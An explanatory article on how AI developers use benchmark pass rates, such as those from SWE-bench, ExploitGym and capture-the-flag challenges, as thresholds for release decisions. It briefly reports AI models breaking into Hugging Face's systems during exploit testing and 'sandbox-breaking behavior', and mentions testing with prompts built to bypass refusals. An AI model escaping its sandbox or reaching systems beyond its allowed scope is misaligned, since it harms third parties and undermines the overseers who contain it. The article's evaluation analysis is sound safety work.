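# Pass-rate thresholds as release criteria for AI coding and exploit capabilities

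## What is a pass-rate threshold, and what does it decide?

A pass-rate threshold is a test score that helps a company decide how to release an AI model. The model attempts a set of tasks, and its pass rate is the share it completes. Some company rules allow a model to go on sale if it reaches the threshold, while others require its developer to test it further, add safeguards or limit who can use it.

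Large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and code, can now write and repair software with little supervision. A model that can navigate a large program may also be able to turn a flaw in it into an exploit, a working means of gaining unauthorised access. Defenders use exploits to judge which flaws to repair first, and attackers use them to break in. Developers therefore test both coding and exploit abilities before release, and many have written down in advance how they will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the twelve policies define levels of ability that call for new safeguards.

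### A coding task from instruction to verdict

SWE-bench is the best-known set of coding tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from real repairs to twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a note in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the repair, which averages about 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how.

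One task is to fix a reported issue in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's username check accepts names with a stray line break at the end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the original fix, which changes the end of a text pattern in two places. The model sees neither this fix nor the tests used to check its own. It works inside a harness, the software that provides its instructions and its tools for searching and editing files, and sets limits on time and tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). An attempt is one run, from the instructions to the submitted patch.

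A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is a program that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass only once the fault is gone. Those in the second group passed before the repair and must still pass after it. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that corrects the usernames but breaks something else scores the same as no patch.

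### An exploit task from instruction to verdict

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 exploit tasks based on known security flaws in real software. The model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers the flaw but is not itself an attack. It then has two hours to run code with unauthorized privileges on an isolated target machine.

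To prove to the grader that this happened, the model must submit a flag, a freshly generated secret string that each target stores where no permitted action can reach it. A correct flag is necessary but not sufficient. A second grader, itself an AI agent, reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the flaw in the task rather than an unrelated shortcut, such as an easier flaw elsewhere in the program. This check helps researchers measure one skill cleanly, but it Discards some evidence that matters to someone worried about harm, since a model that used another route still gained access.

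Other designs do not rely on a single flag. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) sets 40 tasks on web applications, and its instructions list eight outcomes, any of which counts as success. A grader running alongside the application checks whether one has occurred. Zhu and colleagues also prepared a reference solution for every task, which took 5 to 24 hours each, so they know that no failure is due to an impossible task.

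### From attempts to a pass rate

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest model that Wang and colleagues tested on ExploitGym. It succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, a pass rate of 17.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120, or 13.4%. The researchers switched off the models' safeguards in the main experiments to measure what the models could do, including on tasks they might otherwise refuse.

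A model's results vary between attempts, so a pass rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model succeeds on a task three times in four, then over three independent attempts it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Something close to the lower figure matters to a customer who relies on a coding assistant every day, while the higher one matters to an attacker who can retry without getting caught.

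### Two rules for one score

Suppose that a model solves 12 of 20 tasks, a pass rate of 60%, and that the developer has drawn a line at 50%.

Under a quality gate, a product may ship only if its score is at or above a set threshold. Such checks are routine at companies that sell coding tools. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, takes about 100 working projects, breaks them so that their tests fail, and checks whether a candidate model can make the tests pass again. It runs these and thousands of other tests before any change to the live product, and uses the results to help choose which models to support. That choice sometimes requires judgment, because a model may write suggestions that users accept more often but take longer to produce them. For tasks that a product already handles, Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100%, because any drop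 means that something has broken. Two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, likewise see the main purpose of such tests as catching changes that make a product worse. They advise teams to watch pass rates over many runs rather than block a change because of one noisy result.

Under a capability trigger, a score at or above the threshold leads to further assessment, stronger safeguards or restricted release, so the same 12 out of 20 now counts against release. Magic, a company that builds coding models, adopted a rule of this type, which METR quotes. If a Magic model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. Magic's rule uses a coding test, but it is a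 capability trigger because of what the company must do after a high score. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher score on ExploitGym reflects stronger exploitation ability or greater risk, and not necessarily a better or safer model.

The same scoring error has opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose 4 of the 12 successes came from contamination, meaning that the model had met those tasks or their solutions during training, and it could otherwise have solved only 8 of the 20. Its real pass rate is 40%. The quality gate lets through a model that is not good enough, while the capability trigger produces a false alarm and the developer restricts a model that did not need it. Suppose instead that the model solves 12 tasks but a defective grader rejects 4 of the correct answers. The quality gate blocks a good product, while the capability trigger produces a miss and the developer releases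 a model without the safeguards it needs.

Both kinds of fault occur. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and it found signs of contamination in that model and in competitors' models. Anthropic describes the opposite problem with a model that scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after staff corrected faults in the tasks and grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The first score is below a 50% threshold and the second is above it. Whether it is more cautious to round a doubtful score up or down depends on which rule uses the score, and sometimes both do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that the company's capability measurements inform both deployment and safety decisions.

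### From a harm scenario to a decision

A quality gate relies on the fairly short inference that the tasks resemble the work customers will want done. A capability trigger relies on a longer inference, because nobody can test the harm itself. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out that inference for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a risk is acceptable.

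In one worked example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure. To succeed, that person would need at least apprentice-level help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. As a proxy for that ability, testers run the model on tasks with hidden flags and compare its score with a threshold that represents what an apprentice would achieve. If the score is below the threshold, the developer argues that the model cannot give the attacker that help, and releases it without special safeguards for that risk.

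Every link can fail, and most of the failures below appear in Goemans and colleagues' own list of challenges to the argument.

| Link | What can break |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | A new kind of attack may resemble none of the scenarios that the developer wrote down. |
| Ability needed | Attackers may reach the same harm through a different combination of skills, which nobody tested. |
| Tasks standing in for the ability | The tasks may represent real attacks poorly, and a developer eager to release has a reason to pick tasks that the model fails. |
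| Score | Weak tools, too little time or a model's refusals may hide part of what it can do. |
| Line | Without results from people of known skill on the same tasks, the number corresponds to no known level of danger. |
| Decision | Commercial pressure may keep the developer from acting on the result, above all if the right response is to withdraw a product. |

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, and it is always incomplete. In a passage that METR reproduces, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do.

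These weaknesses matter more when a model scores below the threshold, because the developer then concludes that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and that conclusion is justified only if every step in the reasoning from the score is sound. A score above the threshold supports a more modest conclusion, that the developer should investigate further or take precautions.

Developers can make test tasks more closely reflect real-world harm, but this takes more work. The least demanding method in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is to compare a new model's scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe enough to release. A more demanding method tests for a particular skill whose absence, experts believe, stops most would-be attackers. The most direct method simulates a large part of the attack, for instance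 by having novices attempt it with and without the model and comparing the results.

### Words and numbers

The companies' policies mostly define the dangerous level of ability in words, as a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Because this level is defined by an effect in the world, a score of 50% on one set of tasks, with one harness and one grader, is at most evidence about whether a model has reached it.

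A threshold described in words also stays useful longer than a pass rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Those models would have fallen well short of a 50% threshold at the start of that period and easily passed it by the end. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and a threshold on that test then no longer separates them either.

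People can argue about whether a qualitative threshold has been met. Goemans and colleagues accept this and use one for overall risk, because they think attaching test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the field does not yet have. Microsoft says in its own policy that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility across models and contexts. That flexibility is useful when a test turns out to be flawed, but it is a risk when a launch date is close and the result is inconvenient, which is the best reason for wanting a number as well. Magic could dispute whether LiveCodeBench was a sensible choice of test, but it could not easily dispute that a score of 51% would exceed its 50% threshold.

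Numbers are also quick and easy to compare. A template policy by METR lets developers use low-cost tests to show that their models are well behind the leading ones, and reserves thorough evaluations for models that have caught up. A comparison between two models works only if both were tested on the same tasks under similar conditions, but it can then save the weaker model's developer weeks of expert testing.

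*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes how to use a pass-rate threshold to assign a model a capability level. Irregular groups tasks by difficulty, works out the model's success rate at each difficulty, and picks a threshold in advance, such as 10%. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate drops to that threshold. Irregular concedes that this loses detail but defends it because a decision often needs one clear number. Judging risk from that number also requires working out which attacks a model at that level would make possible.

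## How do AI developers use pass rates when they decide on a release?

At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, staff run coding and exploit tests on each major new model, and experts then judge whether the results show that it has reached one of the capability thresholds in the company's framework. This is difficult, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), because a company must decide what level of cyber ability calls for a response, gather evidence on whether a model has reached it, and work out which safeguards would be enough. In the decisions that the three developers have explained most fully, they usually started with a pass rate and used other evidence to reach a conclusion.

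### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests and safeguards for the company's newest major model, gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that a user can name a broad goal and the model will work out a new way to attack hardened targets and carry out the whole attack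 itself. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack. Neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many".

In 2025 OpenAI tracked its models' progress with capture-the-flag challenges, which a model solves by recovering a hidden flag. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for coding, solved 76% that November. A 50% threshold would have separated the two, but OpenAI did not treat the higher-scoring model as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first model it treated as High came out in February 2026. By September, OpenAI had retired both these challenges and CVE-Bench, the tests it had used to assess the High level, because models were scoring so well.

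### The Astra decision

After several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, lists the measures that followed. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it set up monitors to watch every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. "Cannot rule out" is a low bar, so OpenAI had precautions in place weeks before it reached a final decision.

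Over those weeks OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, only partly because of Astra's test scores. The company had already paused some training for two weeks because other models, while running ExploitGym, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. OpenAI gave that score limited weight because it suspected contamination, and built a second set from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new set too. While working on that set, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

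The other scores varied widely from test to test:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out what 262 compiled programs do without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 challenges on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber: Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 38.1% | 15.0% |
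| CyScenarioBench: Irregular's ten long attack tasks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A 50% threshold would have flagged Astra on the first and last of these tests but not on the two in the middle. The only consistent result across the four tests is that Astra is much stronger than the previous model, which does not establish that it is Critical.

OpenAI also ran tests led by experts. Its security staff gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system,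 Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

These tests come much closer to the wording of the Critical conditions than any pass rate does, because the flaws were new and the targets were real products. But the sample is very small. The company named only two kinds of target, a browser and an operating system, which is weak evidence about "many" critical systems. Irregular's results were evidence against the Critical level, since its testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued that the model fell short, but it chose the higher level based on all the evidence together.

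The Critical designation delayed Astra's release by some weeks but did not stop it, and it led OpenAI to restrict who could use which abilities. OpenAI published the system card and released the model on 3 September, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests with prompts designed to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the public a version that blocks advanced security work and gave a small group of testers access to the rest, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

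### A high score below an unpublished line

OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on AI self-improvement, its category for models that could speed up AI research, concluding from a set of research tests that Astra had not reached the High level. One of the tests contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold for High.

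The system card does not give that threshold or indicate whether OpenAI chose it before seeing the score. The threshold must be higher than 78.05%, but Astra could have missed it by anywhere from one bug to nine.

OpenAI discloses more about biology in the same document, listing four tests for the High level with a threshold for each, mostly taken from human experts' scores. On one test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.44%. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests. On one of those three, it scored 63.33% against a threshold of 80%, and exceeded it only because OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on this evidence. Of its decisions on Astra, this one comes closest to following directly from published numbers,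 but OpenAI still describes it as a precaution that further laboratory studies could overturn.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), which calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives attackers enough help "with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". No test measures this directly, so Google sets an alert threshold at a lower level of ability, which a model should reach while there is still time to respond. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a plan.

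Google's alert thresholds no longer have to be numbers. In an earlier version of its framework, from 2025, Google planned "early warning evaluations" with a specific alert threshold. Under version 3.1, an alert threshold can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the two levels work together. Google and an outside partner built 50 challenges around the skills that serious attacks require, such as gathering information about a target and staying hidden. Twelve are "hard", meaning they would suit an experienced security professional. Models get between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counts it as solved if the model captures the flag at least once.

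The earlier Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, but it solved two of these with shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. The experts counted both, which is the cautious choice under a capability trigger. Excluding them would have lowered the score to 9.

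It probably made no difference to the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity, so unless Google had since raised that threshold, 9 solved challenges would have been enough to reach it. This is hard to check because the report gives no figure for the threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro therefore met the alert threshold, and Google had to determine whether it had also reached the critical level. Google had expected the 12 challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones. Each of these simulates a whole attack in several stages. The model might have to find a way in, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish. Google judged that the model was below the critical level and released it, but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

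That zero is good evidence that the model could not carry out such an attack alone, but weaker evidence about the critical level, which concerns how much the model helps human attackers. In its own analysis of the risk, Google estimates how far AI could cut the cost of each stage of an attack, and a model that completes most stages can cut costs a good deal and still score zero. Google called the results preliminary and did not publish how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each challenge. Outside testers found that it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones, which fits Google's conclusion without proving it. The experts who reviewed the results had to judge for themselves whether the model helped attackers enough to reach the critical level.

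### Moving an alert threshold after a model reaches it

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold. A threshold that every new model reaches soon gives Google little information. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google's response may include "updating the alert threshold" if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level.

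This is a reasonable way to keep the thresholds up to date, and the framework also lets Google adjust alert thresholds when progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small. But Google can also raise a threshold after its own model has crossed it, and the only condition is that Google itself judges that the crossing did not matter much. Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

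By autumn 2026 Google was less sure that its models were below the critical levels. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of its thresholds, and complains that many of the scores were impossible to interpret. The model card also states that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", a quality gate used alongside the capability triggers. Google's rule is to treat a model that may have reached a critical level as though it had. Google gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders first and planned to widen access in steps, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

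A month later it did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon. The model succeeded on 54.8% of ExploitGym's tasks with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). The best model in Wang and colleagues' tests earlier that year succeeded on 17.5%, but the comparison is rough because the task set and test conditions differed. Help Net Security reports both the score and the limits on access but does not state a connection between them.

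### Anthropic's numeric lines

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) sums up the policy's underlying principle as "if-then", the same logic as a capability trigger. Such a rule requires a way to tell whether a model has reached the specified capability level, and in the system cards for its 2025 models Anthropic set numerical thresholds for several tests. One test used coding tasks as a sign of whether a model could do AI research on its own. Its threshold was a 50% pass rate on the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human engineers had checked. The hard tasks were those the engineers thought would take more than an hour.

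A 50% threshold on repairs to existing software was useful as evidence that a model could not automate research, because a model that failed most of these tasks was unlikely to be able to do something much harder. Once scores came close to the threshold, that argument weakened, and Anthropic had nothing equally simple to replace it with. A score above the threshold could never show directly that a model could automate research.

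In February 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research. But it conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a written case about the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own, and how the company had dealt with that risk. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which met much of this requirement without the company having to be certain whether the model had crossed the threshold.

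### Why Anthropic dropped pre-set levels

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. The company had found its pre-set thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but staff could not tell whether the models had passed it.

In biology, for example, Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty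 left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Measurement was one of Anthropic's three reasons for the change. The other two, which a better benchmark would not have resolved, were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of the safeguards that the old policy would have required at higher levels. The company thought no single developer could achieve some of those safeguards.

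Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead of fixed levels, it calls for analysis and a strong argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The policy keeps one numerical threshold, for automated research, which applies when AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. A pass rate is only indirect evidence that this threshold has been met, because the threshold concerns the speed of a whole field.

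### A restriction that no threshold required

Of the four thresholds in Version 3.0, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks by people who use the model.

Yet Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber ability. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities, and that a limited group of partners would instead use the model for defensive security work. The policy's thresholds did not require this. Version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, clarifies that Anthropic may take measures such as pausing development whenever it thinks them appropriate, even if the policy does not require them.

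A fixed threshold for cyber capabilities might have led to the same decision, or it might have failed to detect the danger if it had been based on the wrong test. Without one, the public had no way to know in advance which results would lead to a restriction or end it.

Anthropic has since made the restriction standard. In June 2026 it released a single model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, based its argument on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release and which the company had judged to pose very low risk from misaligned behaviour.

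Evidence other than test scores has also changed Anthropic's assessments. With version 5.1 of the two models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. In a test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks tasks such as writing exploits and passes those requests to an older model, though in early testing it blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Organisations can apply for the unrestricted version through a verification programme.

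Anthropic now also judges its models against a cyber level called Tier 2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's definition: a model at this level can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously", develop new means of attack and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2. The model had solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%) on ExploitGym and had come close to the maximum score on ExploitBench. Astra reached the maximum on ExploitBench, and OpenAI placed it at its highest level. The two companies reached opposite verdicts on models with near-perfect scores on the same test, although their definitions and the rest of their evidence also differed.

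### Expert judgement and its critics

The best argument for expert judgement is that fixed thresholds would have worked badly in these cases. A 50% threshold on Irregular's FrontierCyber would have cleared Astra, which scored 38% there but also broke into a fully updated browser. A 50% threshold on OpenAI's old capture-the-flag challenges would have flagged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and every strong model after it. Experts can notice that a perfect score may reflect memory, or that a shortcut hardly made a challenge easier, and they can ask for a new test when an old one stops being informative. In several of these cases, their judgement was also stricter than the rules required. OpenAI chose the Critical level on mixed evidence, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although none of its thresholds required it to.

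A company that can discount a high score for good reasons can also do so for bad ones, and outsiders can't tell which it has done. thezvi thinks that Anthropic's process leads to good decisions most of the time, and agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not call for the next level of precautions in biology, but objects that the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, every decision that a model is below the threshold can look reasonable, and the company may never notice that it should have stopped. thezvi asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind on both biology and cybersecurity.

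Developers have also dropped promises to define safety levels and their evaluations in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one such case from May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, along with the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model approaching it, before it trained a model at the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that lower level, its policy described the next level's thresholds in general terms but did not include the detailed evaluations. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. That is true, but critics object that the company was free to revise the commitment before it came due. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life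 Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that the largest developers weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. The institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

Such disputes can continue even when a developer publishes a number, as happened with the one that remains in Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it said it believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI progress, which would have met the threshold for automated research. thezvi pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argued that nobody could rule out a factor of 2 on that evidence. A day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in the paperwork for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and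 did not concede that current ones had met it. Critics could challenge the company's reasoning because they had a figure to compare with the estimate, whereas for Tier 2 in cybersecurity they have only the definition.

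## How are coding and exploit tasks chosen and scored?

A pass rate describes a model's results on one set of tasks, and it supports conclusions about other work only if that work resembles the tasks. People who build coding and exploit tests can't draw a random sample of the repairs or attacks that matter, because no complete list exists. They take tasks from public records or have experts write them, and keep the ones they can run and grade.

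A model's scores can differ a great deal between two sets of exploit tasks, even when both consist of known flaws in real software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 30.3% on ExploitGym.

### How a merged code change becomes a task

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers narrowed the collection in three steps:

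1. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files. A contributor who edits the tests has probably added a check that the issue is gone.
2. They restored the project to its state before the change, added the contributor's new tests, and ran the tests without the fix and then with it.
3. They dropped every candidate that would not install, or in which no test went from failing to passing.

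About one pull request in forty passed the selection process. When a model attempts a task, the grader reruns every test that passed with the pull request's fix, including tests that also passed without it.

The surviving tasks come from popular projects whose contributors write tests and whose users write up their problems. Programmers also decide what to build, design systems from scratch and trace faults that nobody has described, but little of that work produces a merged change with an issue and a test attached. So a 60% pass rate on SWE-bench means that the model can make 60% of a certain kind of well-documented repair in Python. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes versions that other researchers have since built for Java and other languages, for faults that show up in screenshots, and for adding whole features. Each version measures a different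 population of tasks, so a 50% threshold set for one can't simply be applied to another.

Turning old changes into tasks used to take a lot of manual work, mostly to get each project running as it did at the time. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system in which language models do this work. Using GPT-4.1-mini, it produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues in four programming languages, at an average cost of 4.5 cents each. The other 60% dropped out, and there is no reason to think that the projects that are easiest to set up are typical in how hard they are to repair.

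SWE-Factory also found a problem with the rule that a test must fail before the fix and pass after it. Some tests fail before the fix only because they cannot start, for instance because they call a function that the fix introduces. A model could repair the bug properly, give its new function a different name, and still fail. SWE-Factory advises against using such tasks because they make models look weaker than they are.

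### What reviewers remove, and what that does to the score

An automatic filter can confirm that a test's result changes, but not that the issue describes what the test will check. OpenAI therefore had professional developers review SWE-bench tasks, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), three reviewers checked whether each task had a clear description, valid tests and an environment that ran consistently, and OpenAI removed the tasks with problems. Some flawed tests remained in SWE-bench Verified.

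The review made failures easier to interpret, because failing a clear, solvable task reflects a weakness in the model rather than a flaw in the task. It also made the task set less like ordinary work, where many requests are vague and part of the job is finding out what the user meant.

An invented example shows how much such filtering can change a score. A model attempts 100 tasks. Ten are impossible, and it fails them all. Ten are ambiguous, and it solves two of them by guessing what the tests require. It solves all 25 easy tasks and 20 of the remaining 55, so its pass rate is 47%. If reviewers remove the impossible and ambiguous tasks, the rate rises to 56% (45 of 80). If they then remove the easy tasks because every good model solves them, it falls to 36% (20 of 55). The model is above a 50% threshold only when the impossible and ambiguous tasks are removed and the easy ones are kept.

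Removing broken tasks corrects an error, since no model could have earned those points. If the easy tasks are removed, however, the pass rate measures how much of the difficult work a model can do, rather than how much of all the work. That is often more useful to know, but a threshold chosen for the full set no longer applies.

SWE-bench Pro is deliberately hard. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* describes the benchmark's tasks as longer, set in more complex projects, and requiring more exploration before the model can start a repair. Leading models' low initial scores reflect that choice of tasks, since the same models did far better on the easier set at the time.

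Contributors write Terminal-Bench tasks rather than basing them on past code changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam. Contributors write an instruction, prepare a computer environment with the necessary files, and supply a reference solution. They also write the tests that run once the model has stopped, and set limits on time, memory and processing power. Because no historical fix is needed for comparison, a task can be almost anything a person can do by typing commands, such as making a slow database query faster. But the set reflects what its contributors thought of, and version 2.0 has only 89 tasks.

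Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks and repaired them. The repairs raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for some combinations of model and harness, but the two weakest combinations did worse. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard. Making a hard task solvable helps only the models good enough to solve it, so fixing a test set can widen the gap between strong and weak models as well as raise the average score.

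### Where an exploit task begins and ends

An attacker has to choose a target, find a flaw in it, turn the flaw into a working exploit, get past the defences, avoid detection and then use the access. No single test covers all of these steps, so test builders have to decide where the model starts and how far it must get to pass.

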